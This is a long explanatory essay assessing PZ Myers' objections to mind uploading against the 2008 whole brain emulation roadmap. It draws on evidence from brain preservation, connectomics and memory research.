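# PZ Myers' arguments against mind uploading and whole brain emulation

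## What did Myers argue, and what proposal was he answering?

PZ Myers is a developmental biologist at the University of Minnesota Morris who has studied zebrafish brains under the electron microscope. According to *About PZ Myers* on his blog, Pharyngula, he received his doctorate from the University of Oregon's Institute of Neuroscience in 1985. He argued on the blog in 2012 and 2015 that nobody will preserve a human brain, scan it and rebuild it in a computer in the way advocates of mind uploading propose.

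A human brain contains tens of billions of neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals. Neurons pass signals to one another across tiny junctions called synapses, which number more than 100 trillion according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. Whole brain emulation goes further than mapping, by using a computer model to copy one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Mind uploading is whole brain emulation done so that a particular person can carry on, or have a copy, in a computer. Someone could accept that an emulation behaves exactly as a dead friend did and still deny that the friend has survived.

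### The 2008 roadmap

The fullest statement of the proposal is *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008; called the roadmap here, after its subtitle), a report that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. It sets out which technologies an emulation would need and which unanswered questions could stop the project. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, where invited specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology presented their findings and discussed the obstacles. Sandberg and Bostrom described the roadmap as speculative and as a first draft. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes whole brain emulation, hosts a group that is preparing a revised version.

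Myers told his readers that the report was by "a couple of philosophers". That is true of Bostrom, but Sandberg trained in a different field. The mistake is understandable, since Sandberg worked in Oxford's philosophy faculty, which is named on the title page. According to the University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg*, his doctorate from Stockholm University is in computer science, with a thesis on neural network models of memory. CSaP's *Dr Anders Sandberg*, a Cambridge profile, gives the field as computational neuroscience, the study of the brain through mathematical and computer models. Two readers who corrected Myers in the comments, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, said Sandberg had trained in neuroscience. That is closer, but it obscures the fact that Sandberg's research training was in modelling brains, whereas Myers was writing as someone who had fixed and sliced them.

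In the roadmap's procedure, a laboratory first fixes a brain, using chemicals or very fast freezing to hold the tissue in place for microscopy. Machines then cut the brain into thin slices and image each one, probably with electron microscopes, because in 2008 no other method appeared to have the resolution to follow connections down to individual synapses. Software aligns the images, traces every neuron from slice to slice, identifies the synapses and cell types, and estimates how each part behaves. The results go into a database. Finally, a computer runs the model, applying rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next, and connects it to a simulated body in simulated surroundings. Myers called this the slice-and-scan proposal.

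Myers directed most of his criticism at one hypothesis in the roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom held that people could build an emulation before they understood how the brain as a whole produces thought, even if they never came to understand it. If the builders had complete enough data on the small parts and correct rules for how those parts interact, the behaviour of the whole would follow. Sandberg and Bostrom did think that researchers would need some understanding of the brain to know which data matter and to test the result.

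Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into two phases. In the first, researchers would scan and simulate small pieces of tissue to learn whether emulation is feasible and what level of detail it requires, from whole brain regions down to single molecules. In the second, they would automate the process and apply it to larger and larger brains, starting with a simple animal such as the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, then moving to an insect or a snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human.

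The roadmap attached no years to those milestones. The dates in it concern computers. The authors calculated when a million dollars would first buy enough processing power for a human brain in real time, on the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power, continued unchanged. The answer varied enormously with the level of detail:

| What the emulation would model | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computer trend |
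|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of small compartments within each neuron | 2033 | 2068 |
| Individual molecules | 2111 | 2201 |

The authors drew a rough conclusion from these figures: human emulation should be possible before mid-century if emulating the brain at the electrical level is enough. That claim is broader than their calculation supports, since the calculation shows only when hardware might stop being the obstacle. They thought it was much harder to forecast progress in handling tissue and in inferring a neuron's function from its image, because few people worked on those problems and there was little money behind the work.

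### The sequence of the dispute

In August 2010 Myers, already a critic of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, disputed his estimate of how much code it would take to simulate a brain. Kurzweil had argued that the brain's design is in the genome, that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, that half of this concerns the brain, and that a million lines of code might therefore be enough. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers replied that the genome contains no such design. It supplies molecular tools, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their environment during development. Kurzweil answered that Myers had misreported him. He said that his timeline was two decades, not one, and that he had offered the genome figure as evidence about the brain's complexity, not as a method of reverse-engineering it. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t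 understand the brain*, Myers said that the date made no difference to him and that the argument also failed as evidence, since the number of transistors in a processor does not limit the complexity of the software that runs on it. Neither post was about uploading, but in the second Myers remarked that emulating Kurzweil's own brain would be a far more specific task than recreating a generic human one, a point he returned to five years later.

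In July 2012, the blogger Chris Hallquist published a short summary of slice-and-scan uploading and asked what would follow if it gave a sufficiently accurate simulation. Myers replied on Freethought Blogs, in a post titled "And everyone gets a robot pony!", that it would not and could not give one. He said he had read the paper Hallquist recommended, and accused Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote it, of turning an intractable problem into an assumption. They did assume that some workable level of detail exists, but they listed this openly among their assumptions and wrote that emulation would be infeasible if it proved false. Myers also confused this paper with another that Hallquist had cited, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". As a critic pointed out in *Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* (2013), that second paper is the source of a passage Myers attacked about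 moving software minds to faster hardware.

In August 2015 Myers wrote an admiring post, Freethought Blogs' *Reconstructing a brain* (2015), about a new reconstruction of a 1,500-cubic-micrometre speck of mouse cortex from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman. He recalled cutting serial sections with glass knives and collecting them a few at a time on copper grids. He praised the team for automating the job and for their candour in asking in print whether the results justified the effort. He contrasted these "real scientists" with Kurzweil's followers, but the division is less clear than that, because Kenneth Hayworth, the second name on the mouse paper, had taken part in the Oxford workshop of 2007.

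The last of the main posts is Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (October 2015). Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist, had written in the *New York Times* that the complexity of synapses puts uploading far out of reach, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had replied that Miller ignored the pace of technological progress. Myers quoted Miller at length, agreed with him, and added his own objection about copying one individual. He presented Miller as arguing that uploading is not going to happen, but Miller was more guarded. In a passage reproduced in SelfAwarePatterns' *The feasibility of mind uploading* (2015), Miller saw no reason in principle why it could not be achieved in the very far future. Myers' post appears to be his latest on uploading, although Pharyngula's large archive may contain a later one.

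### Myers' claims

Myers never laid out his case in order, but he made five claims across the posts and his own comments under them.

1. **Preservation destroys what is needed.** Cells begin to degrade before any fixative can reach them, and no known method locks a brain of 1.5 kilograms in place quickly enough. What the microscope would record, Myers wrote in 2012, is a dying brain.

2. **No scan records molecular state.** Molecular state means which molecules and ions are present in each part of a cell, in what amounts and what condition. Myers listed what he thought a copy would require: the chemical marks that regulate genes in every nucleus, the scarce molecules at each synapse, the molecules in transit along the cell's transport routes, and the concentration of ions in every compartment. He knew of no technique that captures all this even for a single cell, and he added that the usual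 fixatives alter the chemistry they are meant to preserve.

3. **A copy must match one individual.** Human brains are about equally complex and share a general layout, so what makes a brain one person's is the detail. A machine that ran somebody else's brain, or a blank one with the capacity to learn, would be useless to a person who hoped to survive in it. This is the objection Myers added to Miller's in October 2015.

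4. **A brain cannot run without a body and a world.** Myers made this point in a comment in 2012. A brain depends on hormones, on the rest of the body's physiology and on sensation, and a simulation that left them out would amount to a brain in a sensory deprivation tank.

5. **An emulation cannot simply be sped up.** Neurons respond to the timing of signals, including small differences in when two inputs arrive, and different nerve fibres conduct differently. Myers concluded that nobody could turn up the speed without disrupting the interactions on which the brain relies.

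Answering one of these objections would not answer the others. Uploading would still require a scanner if the fixative were perfect, and it would still require a body if the scanner were perfect too. However, the objections about preservation and scanning share a premise. Myers stated it most plainly in another comment on the 2012 post, where he wrote that anyone who copies a brain without understanding how its parts work has to copy every molecule. He accepted that a different method could work with less detail. Researchers could work out what signals enter and leave a region of the brain and model how the tissue processes them, as some were already doing for parts of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. He was therefore arguing against something narrower than brain simulation in general.

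It is less clear how strongly Myers meant this conclusion. In 2012 he flatly wrote "It can't", but most of the reasons he then gave concern the techniques of the day. In October 2015 he went further and argued that copying a brain would require freezing it in an instant, capturing the state of every molecule, rebuilding the whole brain while nothing in it reacted, and restarting it all at once. He thought this would run into physical limits on how precisely anyone can manipulate molecules. Even then, he concluded only that this was not "a realistic proposal".

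### The steam-powered horse

The 2012 post closes with the analogy behind its title. Myers wrote that if singularitarians (people who expect a sudden, transformative leap in machine intelligence) had been nineteenth-century engineers, they would have planned the future of transport by cutting up horses, replacing the muscles with hydraulics, and shovelling more coal into the horse's belly to make it go faster.

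The analogy's first point is about method. Engineers who wanted faster transport did better by building machines on mechanical principles than by imitating an animal part by part, and people who want intelligent machines should likewise not begin by duplicating a product of evolution they do not understand. The second point is about speed. The coal is meant to ridicule the idea that an intricate living system goes faster when given more power.

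This is reasonable advice on how to build artificial intelligence, but it is unclear whom it contradicts. Shulman asked in the comments which singularitarians Myers had in mind, since Sandberg and Bostrom had not claimed that brain emulation would arrive before other forms of powerful AI, and Kurzweil expected the study of the brain to improve software, not to end in a slavish copy. The analogy is much weaker against uploading as a means of survival, because a person who wants to be uploaded cares above all about resemblance, while a traveller does not need a locomotive to resemble any particular horse. Myers recognised this in 2015, when he raised the need to match one individual as a separate objection.

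The analogy also fits his broader comments on AI. In the same post he wrote that he is not against AI and expects great advances from it. Three years later he agreed with Marcus that people might someday build something as complicated as a brain, and added that they already do so whenever they make a baby. But he rejected the idea of making an exact copy of one existing brain in a material other than living tissue.

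## Can a whole brain be preserved and scanned?

Brain cells hold very little energy in reserve. When blood stops flowing, a person loses consciousness after a few seconds, and the brain's stores of vital molecules run down within about five minutes, according to National Geographic. The pumps that keep sodium out of each cell and potassium inside it then fail. Sodium enters, water follows, and the cells swell. Calcium also enters and activates enzymes that digest the cell's own proteins and membranes. *Ultrastructure of human brain tissue vitrified from autopsy revealed by cryo-ET* describes how cells that last longer respond to the stress by breaking down more protein and changing which genes they transcribe. Some of this is reversible. Researchers who pumped an oxygen-carrying fluid through pig brains up to four hours after death restored metabolism and some synaptic activity, though no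 brain-wide electrical activity. But a scan records the brain as it is at fixation, after the ions have moved.

Chemical fixatives stop the decay by binding molecules together. Glutaraldehyde, a standard fixative for electron microscopy, links proteins to one another and anchors them to the cell's internal skeleton, so enzymes stop working. Almost all decay stops within a few minutes of pumping it into the brain, and after an hour the brain can sit at room temperature for days, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *21st Century Medicine’s Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*.

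Fast freezing needs no fixative. If the temperature drops quickly enough, water solidifies as a glass before its molecules can line up into crystals. Slower cooling lets ice crystals grow and tear through membranes. Ice also excludes salt, so the remaining liquid becomes saltier and draws water out of the cells.

Myers wrote in 2012 that chemicals take hundreds of milliseconds to fix even a small specimen, and that the tissue visibly degenerates in that time. Slamming a specimen against a block at the temperature of liquid helium freezes it in about 0.1 milliseconds, he wrote, but preservation is excellent only to a depth of about 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and by 20 micrometres ice disrupts the tissue.

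Even if a laboratory could press such a block against the entire human cortex, including the parts hidden in its folds, less than 0.1 per cent of the brain would be well preserved. The cortex has an area of roughly 0.2 square metres, so a well-preserved layer 5 micrometres deep would have a volume of about one cubic centimetre, compared with about 1,300 for the whole brain. Myers credited the method with preserving a single layer of cells, which is generous because the body of a typical cortical neuron is more than 5 micrometres across.

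The depth limit applies only to freezing from outside, because heat has to escape through tissue that conducts it poorly. A fixative can travel through the blood vessels, and capillaries pass within a few tens of micrometres of nearly every neuron. Neuroscientists routinely fix whole animal brains this way. Myers objected to the speed and side effects of chemical fixation, but provided the blood vessels are open, neither gets worse with depth the way freezing does.

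### Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation

A brain may have to be stored for a very long time before uploading is possible, and fixed tissue does not last indefinitely at room temperature. Cold storage would help if ice did not form. Laboratories prevent ice with cryoprotectants, antifreeze compounds such as ethylene glycol. In an unfixed brain, however, these draw out so much water that the brain shrinks to half its size and its wiring becomes almost impossible to follow. The review *Structural brain preservation* advises raising the concentration gradually to limit the damage, but an unfixed brain keeps decaying while this happens.

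Aurelia Song, who then published as Robert McIntyre, and the cryobiologist Gregory Fahy got around this in 2015 by chemically fixing the brain first. At the company 21st Century Medicine, they pumped glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels of rabbits and pigs. They then added the cryoprotectant ethylene glycol, steadily raising its concentration to 65 per cent, according to the company, and cooled the brain to about −135 °C, at which it sets as a glass. Song (2026) recalled in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* that the hardest part was getting the cryoprotectant past the blood–brain barrier, the tightly sealed lining of the brain's capillaries.

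The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit, had offered a prize since 2010 for preserving the connectome of a whole mammal brain in a form likely to last a century. Its president, Kenneth Hayworth, spent three days in Song's laboratory. He watched her preserve a rabbit's brain and a pig's brain, put tamper-proof seals on the samples whenever he left them, and later cut and imaged them himself. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* states that the rabbit was alive when the fixative went into its carotid arteries. Hayworth and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung then traced neurons through the images. The rabbit brain won the small-mammal prize in 2016, and the pig brain won the large-mammal prize in 2018.

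The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* reports that the pig's synapses looked as good as those in ordinary connectomics samples and that its nerve fibres appeared traceable. Hayworth saw no ice damage. The worst flaw was scattered abnormal clumps of fat inside cells, probably a side effect of fixation.

This is strong evidence that fixation can reach deep tissue, but weaker evidence that every synapse in the pig's brain survived. Hayworth imaged one pseudo-randomly chosen spot in each of four slices, plus several other regions. The largest image blocks from those four slices total about 72,000 cubic micrometres, less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre. The foundation had also helped fund the experiments it later judged, although it released the raw images for anyone to check. It did not support offering the procedure to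 people. *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, the Brain Preservation Foundation's announcement of the pig result, explained that one laboratory demonstration was not enough for that.

By then Song had co-founded Nectome, a company that intended to do that. In March 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported its plan to anaesthetise terminally ill customers and pump embalming chemicals into their carotid arteries while they were still alive. Fortune (2018) reported that the founders described the process as "100% fatal". *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) reported that Nectome had already taken more than $200,000 in deposits. The MIT Media Lab announced that it would end its research subcontract with the company, on the grounds that nobody knows which kinds of molecule a method must preserve to keep a memory. Jens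 Foell, a neuroscientist at Florida State University, made a similar point in Live Science's *You Should Be Very Skeptical of Nectome's Deadly 'Mind-Uploading Service'*. He thought the pig result "cool" but noted that proteins far smaller than a synapse, some of them short-lived, also govern how a neuron fires. Both critics questioned whether preserving the wiring is enough, without disputing the pig images.

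### The effect of delay after death

Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* said the large-animal prize would go to a method that a hospital or hospice could adopt "immediately upon clinical death". But the winning procedure had to begin before death, which end-of-life laws do not allow for people. Song spent years adapting it to begin after death. She had expected a window of about two hours, but her results persuaded her that it was far shorter.

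The table compares three of Song's cases with one from *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, a 2026 report on a patient whose brain was placed in fixative after an autopsy the next morning.

| Brain | Time from death to fixation | What the electron microscope showed |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | Procedure began after 5 minutes | Traceable wiring |
| Pig | Surgery took 4.5 minutes, within a 12-minute limit | Wiring that appears traceable |
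| Human | About 90 minutes | Untraceable wiring; fixative never reached some regions |
| Human | About 20 hours | Visible synapses, but extensive holes in the tissue |

Preservation must start soon after the heart stops, because clotting blood and swelling tissue close the blood vessels and block fluid pumped in later. According to a newspaper account quoted in a blog post also titled *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026), Nectome's preprint on the pigs put the deadline for starting at about 14 minutes after the heart stops. Song (2026), in *Less Dead*, set it at 12 minutes for customers, who must be terminally ill, travel to a centre in Oregon and die there with medical assistance. Outside Nectome, McKenzie (2025) developed a perfusion method on 77 human donors and also found it hard to get consistently good results after death.

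Song is selling the procedure, so outside checks matter. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, checked the rat brain in the table. He watched the whole procedure, chose the slices with a random number generator and took them to a microscopy laboratory at Berkeley. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged the brain traceable and recommended a $550,000 investment. This was a real test of the chemistry, but a rat's brain is hundreds of times smaller than a person's, and no human brain has yet passed the same test.

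Soaking a brain in fixative avoids blocked vessels but is far slower. In *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) started with human brains from donors who had been dead for roughly two to five days. They kept the brains in formaldehyde solution for at least a month, and the cryoprotectant then took about nine months to spread throughout them. When they tried a faster process on samples of dog brain, ice crystals formed in the white matter. Their method is meant for brain banks, where it may be very useful, but it cannot reverse any damage that occurred before fixation.

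Myers' description of a dying brain, with its cells "spewing and collapsing", therefore fits almost every human death, including nearly all that cryonics companies attend. It does not fit the prize-winning animals and may not fit a planned death in which fixation begins within minutes.

### What fixed tissue keeps

Good fixation preserves the shapes of cells, the paths of their fibres and the synapses between them, all visible in published images. Many proteins also keep their positions and enough of their form for antibodies to recognise them, as researchers have shown by attaching fluorescent antibodies to a range of neural proteins in tissue already fixed with glutaraldehyde. Song makes the stronger claim that the method holds virtually all proteins, fats and nucleic acids in place.

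In 2015 Myers wrote on Freethought Blogs that chemical processing had destroyed the information about proteins and ions in the mouse cortex he was discussing. As a general claim about fixation, this is too strong for proteins but better supported for ions, because glutaraldehyde binds proteins but not sodium or calcium. Nothing holds the ions in their compartments while other fluids wash through. Fixation also changes the proteins it holds. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for preserving people, describes the trade-off as excellent structure but an altered molecular state. Antibodies detect only the proteins that an experimenter has chosen to look for, so the complete chemical inventory that Myers asked for in 2012 is still not achievable.

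Other researchers leave out the fixative. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* discusses a 2026 preprint on samples of human cortex stored for four years in liquid nitrogen with cryoprotectant but no fixative. The samples had recognisable synapses and no obvious ice damage, but they had shrunk severely. In separate research, mouse brain tissue cooled to a glass without fixative regained electrical activity after thawing. If tissue can work again, most of its chemistry must have survived, and a fixed brain cannot provide this evidence. So far this has been shown only in small pieces of tissue, which are much easier to cool than a 1.3-litre human brain.

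### From a speck of cortex to a cubic millimetre

For an emulation based on individual neurons, the 2008 roadmap assumed slices 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick and images fine enough to show details 5 nanometres across. Electron microscopes can already produce such images. The difficulty is the amount of data, because a whole human brain at that resolution comes to about 10<sup>21</sup> image points.

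The MICrONS consortium, a large American collaboration, published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in 2025, ten years after the mouse cortex reconstruction that Myers admired. A reconstruction of the complete central nervous system of a male fruit fly followed a year later, and other researchers have begun to use it in simulations.

| Reconstruction | Size | How much larger is a human brain? |
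|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, 2015 | 1,500 cubic micrometres, about 1,700 synapses | About 870 billion times the volume |
| Mouse visual cortex, 2025 | 1 cubic millimetre, about 520 million synapses | About 1.3 million times the volume |
| Male fly central nervous system, 2026 | About 166,000 neurons | About 500,000 times as many neurons |

Five electron microscopes needed roughly six months to image the cubic millimetre. At the same rate, they would take about 650,000 years to image a human brain. A laboratory could shorten that time by buying more microscopes, but it would also have to store the images. The cubic millimetre produced about 1.6 petabytes of them, so a human brain would produce about two million petabytes.

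Most of the labour comes after the imaging. Software traces the fibres, but it sometimes joins two neurons or cuts one in half, and people have to find and correct the errors. They have done this for the whole fly brain, but for only a small share of the neurons in the cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Mainly because of this work, a 2023 study for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a whole mouse connectome would cost billions of dollars and take more than a decade. E11 Bio, a non-profit research group, is trying to reduce the cost to about $100 million. A human brain has about 2,600 times the volume of a mouse brain, so even at that price per cubic millimetre, a human connectome would cost about $260 billion.

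Gary Marcus addressed this kind of obstacle in his reply to Miller. He wrote that two hundred years ago, people thought flying machines were more or less impossible, and nobody could have imagined sequencing a genome for a thousand dollars. He argued that the ratio of complexity to progress is what matters, and he thought there was a very good chance of brain uploads within "a century or two at most". Miller's "wild guess" had been that a brain-sized connectome alone would take centuries.

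On wiring, the record since 2015 favours Marcus. The volume in the table grew about 670,000-fold in ten years, doubling every six months. It would be far too optimistic to predict from this that we will reach a human brain in another ten or eleven years. The 2015 volume was a fully labelled part of a larger block that the team had already imaged, so it understates what microscopes could do at the time, and the 2025 figure includes a great deal of tracing that nobody has corrected. The growth is still real, and it came mostly from automation, as Marcus would have expected.

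Myers replied to the genome example that sequencing became cheap because the task was to read a sequence written in a four-letter alphabet, and that reading it does not explain how it gives rise to a cell. The same distinction applies to brains. Electron microscopes have become much faster at recording shape, but a faster microscope of the same kind will never record the concentration of calcium in a living synapse. Methods that label molecules are improving too, but they have not had a decade of growth comparable to that in mapping wiring, which Marcus's argument requires if an emulation depends on molecular state.

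## How much of a brain would have to be copied?

Myers' 2012 list of what would have to be copied covered almost every aspect of a brain's molecular state. It included the epigenetic state of the nucleus (the marks that regulate genes), the scarce molecules in every dendritic spine (the tiny bulb where a neuron receives signals across a synapse), molecules in transit, and ions.

Miller, whom Myers quoted at length on Freethought Blogs, wrote that an emulation of a synapse from neuron A to neuron B must reproduce the size of the signal that each event in A causes in B. A connectome might give an average strength for each connection, he wrote, but the actual strength changes with every signal A sends, over periods from thousandths of a second to tens of seconds. Learning also alters both the overall strength and the pattern of these short-term changes, over minutes to years. He compared a single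 fixed strength to a description of air traffic that gives only the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

Miller added that each synapse contains more than 1,000 kinds of protein. He suggested that a synapse may need this complexity to control how easily it changes, so that new memories do not overwrite old ones. A simulation without this control would soon lose its memories or have great trouble forming new ones.

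This is a good argument against the view that a wiring diagram is enough, but it gives less support to Myers' full list. The machinery of a thousand proteins is complicated, but if it works in much the same way at every synapse of a given type, researchers could model it once. The scan would then only have to record what differs from one synapse to the next. SelfAwarePatterns made a similar point when discussing Miller's essay, that a lot depends on how standard each neuron and synapse is.

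### The roadmap's levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail. Level 1 contains only large functional modules, and level 11 goes down to quantum interactions between molecules. The table gives their estimates for running a human brain at five of the levels.

| Level | What the model tracks | Storage (petabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of each synapse | 8 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
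| 5. Electrophysiology | Also voltages, ion channels, ion concentrations and neuromodulation in small compartments | 10 | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 7. Proteome | Also the amounts of each protein and the activity of genes | 10,000 | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where groups of proteins sit inside the cell | 1 million | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 10. Individual molecules | The position and movement of every molecule | 310 billion | 10<sup>43</sup> |

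In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough, where level 6 adds neurotransmitters and the other small molecules of metabolism. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. People who attend a workshop on emulation are probably more optimistic than other neuroscientists, so the poll is weak evidence that level 5 would work, though it does show that the participants took molecular detail seriously.

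Sandberg and Bostrom also accepted that a structural scan would miss some of what Myers wanted copied. They wrote that it could lose ongoing electrical activity, calcium concentrations and diffusing neuromodulators, and that the emulation would probably not remember the period just before the scan. They disagreed with Myers about scale separation, their name for the assumption that brains have a level below which the details average out. In the same way, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and viscosity, without tracking individual molecules.

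### The straw-man charge

Hallquist published two follow-up posts on 15 July 2012, the day after Myers' attack. He argued that Myers had not read the roadmap carefully and had missed the pages on levels of detail. In the comments under Myers' post, Shulman pointed out that the roadmap covers a range of levels, including very fine chemical detail. Christiano said the real disagreement was about which level is necessary, and asked why Myers was arguing against "wacky straw men". A reader on another site thought Myers had described molecule-by-molecule emulation fairly but had no grounds for dismissing every other kind.

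*Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* placed Myers' target at level 5 of the roadmap's scale and said that no neuroscientist familiar with the idea had claimed that an emulation needs the epigenetic state of every nucleus. The placement is wrong, because ion concentrations belong to level 5 but gene regulation and scarce proteins enter at level 7, and the positions of molecules inside the cell at level 9. Myers asked for more detail than most of the workshop thought necessary. That is a legitimate position on the roadmap's scale, but he presented it as something Sandberg and Bostrom had overlooked, and he offered little evidence that the coarser levels would fail.

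A computational neuroscientist supported Myers in a comment under the post, writing that it is hard to establish even which receptors a single cell has at a given moment, because nobody yet knows all the relevant molecules to stain for. The commenter also reported that in 2012 a computer took about a minute to simulate 600 milliseconds of one simplified neuron's activity, and that a colleague needed weeks to simulate a single dendrite with realistic molecular diffusion.

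Myers answered the charge in the comments with a dilemma. He argued that copying the brain's parts without understanding them requires copying every molecule, while modelling what each region does with its signals does not.

But Sandberg and Bostrom's plan required researchers to understand each part of the brain well enough to give accurate rules for it, though it didn't require a theory of the whole. This allows a compromise in which researchers would study many living neurons of each type and build a general model of that type. The scan of one person's brain would then supply whatever varies, such as the shape of each neuron, its connections and the size of its synapses.

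The economist Robin Hanson defended this approach in *Reply to Jones on Ems*. He argued that emulating a biological signal processor requires identifying only the properties that carry signals and how each part turns inputs into outputs, which are usually a tiny fraction of its physical detail. His evidence was the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears. Cochlear implants show that a device can do a cell's job without copying its molecules. However, the inner ear does not store memories, and people often need months of practice to understand speech well through an implant. The listener's brain compensates for much of what the device gets wrong, but a whole brain emulation would have no separate brain to compensate for its errors.

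### Which items on the list last?

One of Myers' readers proposed a test in which someone slices up a mobile phone, scans the slices, simulates the phone, and names the third entry in its address book. The challenge is fair because phones store contacts as tiny electric charges, which images of the chip's shape would not show. Another reader replied that the brain probably has no insulators good enough to store memories as charge for years. If so, lasting memories must depend on something more durable, and Myers' items differ greatly in durability.

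| Item on Myers' list | What happens to it in a living cell | Could it store lasting differences between people? |
|---|---|---|
| Ion concentrations | Pumps restore them, usually within seconds or minutes | Very little |
| Molecules in transit | The cell keeps making and delivering replacements | Probably little |
| Scarce molecules in spines | Most last for days or weeks, but their pattern may last longer | Yes |
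| Epigenetic state | Some marks last for years | Possibly |

Surgery provides strong evidence about the first of these. To repair the aorta near the heart, surgeons sometimes cool a patient to around 18 °C and stop the circulation, often for 20 to 40 minutes. In a study published in 2001, Stecker and colleagues monitored 109 such patients and found that electrical activity disappeared from the scalp recording at an average of about 18 °C. Patients generally wake with their memories and personality intact, although longer stoppages raise the risk of brain injury.

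Patients' recovery after being cooled with their circulation stopped counts heavily against Myers' demand that the copyist freeze a brain in an instant and later restart all of it at once. Cooling takes many minutes, ions drift while the blood is still, and activity returns gradually as the patient warms up. The patients' long-term memories cannot depend on an unbroken pattern of electrical activity. But the patients keep nearly all their proteins and epigenetic marks in place throughout, so their recovery doesn't show whether an emulation could leave those out.

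Experiments at lower temperatures go further in stopping the chemistry, but only in small samples. *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article* describes work at 21st Century Medicine in which researchers cooled half-millimetre slices of rat and rabbit hippocampus to a glassy state at −130 °C and stored them for months. After rewarming, the synapses could still undergo long-term potentiation, the lasting increase in strength that many neuroscientists think underlies learning. The slices had therefore kept the ability to learn, but nobody had tested whether they still held anything the animal had learned. The company had not achieved this with an intact rodent brain.

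The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* argues that our bodies constantly copy themselves imperfectly at the molecular scale. Cells replace most synaptic proteins within days or weeks, yet people remember their childhoods, so a memory can't depend on one particular set of molecules. But a cell could still store information in molecular form if old molecules passed their state on to new ones, as some theories of memory propose.

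Hayworth (2015) pointed to experiments on mice as evidence that memory depends on synaptic connections. Researchers labelled the neurons that were active during a frightening experience and made them sensitive to light. When they shone light on those cells, the mice froze as if they remembered. By itself, this shows only that activating the right cells is enough to trigger recall. A 2015 experiment by Tomás Ryan and colleagues addressed storage more directly. Just after training, they gave mice a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The mice then showed no fear in the place where they had received a shock, and the labelled cells lacked the usual strengthening of synapses. Light still brought the fear back, and the labelled cells were still preferentially connected to one another. This suggests that the pattern of connections can hold a memory even when the synapses have not strengthened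 normally.

Epigenetic marks are harder to dismiss. In 2010 Courtney Miller and colleagues trained rats to fear a chamber, waited a month, and then infused the cortex with drugs that interfere with DNA methylation, one kind of epigenetic mark, after which the rats remembered less. The marks may hold part of the memory, or they may only help neurons maintain the synapses that hold it. In the second case, an emulation built from an accurate scan of the synapses could do without the marks, at least until it had to maintain the synapses itself.

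### Can a scan reveal how neurons behave?

The middle course works only if researchers can infer a neuron's behaviour from its image. Some of the evidence is encouraging. In a 2021 study, Holler and colleagues recorded signals between pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then found the connecting synapses under an electron microscope. Signal strength increased roughly linearly with synapse size. Software can also use electron-microscope images alone to identify which neurotransmitter a fly neuron releases. Eckstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that theirs was right for 94 per cent of neurons.

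Miller's short-term changes are a harder case. In 2022 Campagnola and colleagues published measurements of more than a thousand connections in mouse and human cortex. How an excitatory synapse changed during a run of signals depended largely on the type of neuron receiving them, and a general model needs that kind of regularity. But synapses between the same two types of neuron still varied considerably, and it is unclear how much of that variation an image would show.

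Neuromodulation makes the inference harder still. In the crab *Cancer borealis*, a cluster of about 26 neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion controls the stomach muscles. Neuroscientists worked out its main connections decades ago. The cluster produces a fast rhythm, about one cycle a second, that filters food, and a slower rhythm that moves the stomach's grinding teeth. If experimenters cut off neuromodulators, the fast rhythm slows or stops. Different neuromodulators then restore it in different forms, and under some conditions a neuron switches from one rhythm to the other. The wiring stays the same throughout, but the neuromodulators change how the neurons and synapses respond.

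Somebody with only the wiring diagram could not tell which of these rhythms the crab was producing. They would also need to know which receptors each neuron carries and which neuromodulators are present. That is a serious gap in connectomics, but filling it would require far less than recording every molecule. Receptors depend largely on cell type, and neuromodulator levels change from hour to hour in the same animal, so an emulation could probably start from typical values.

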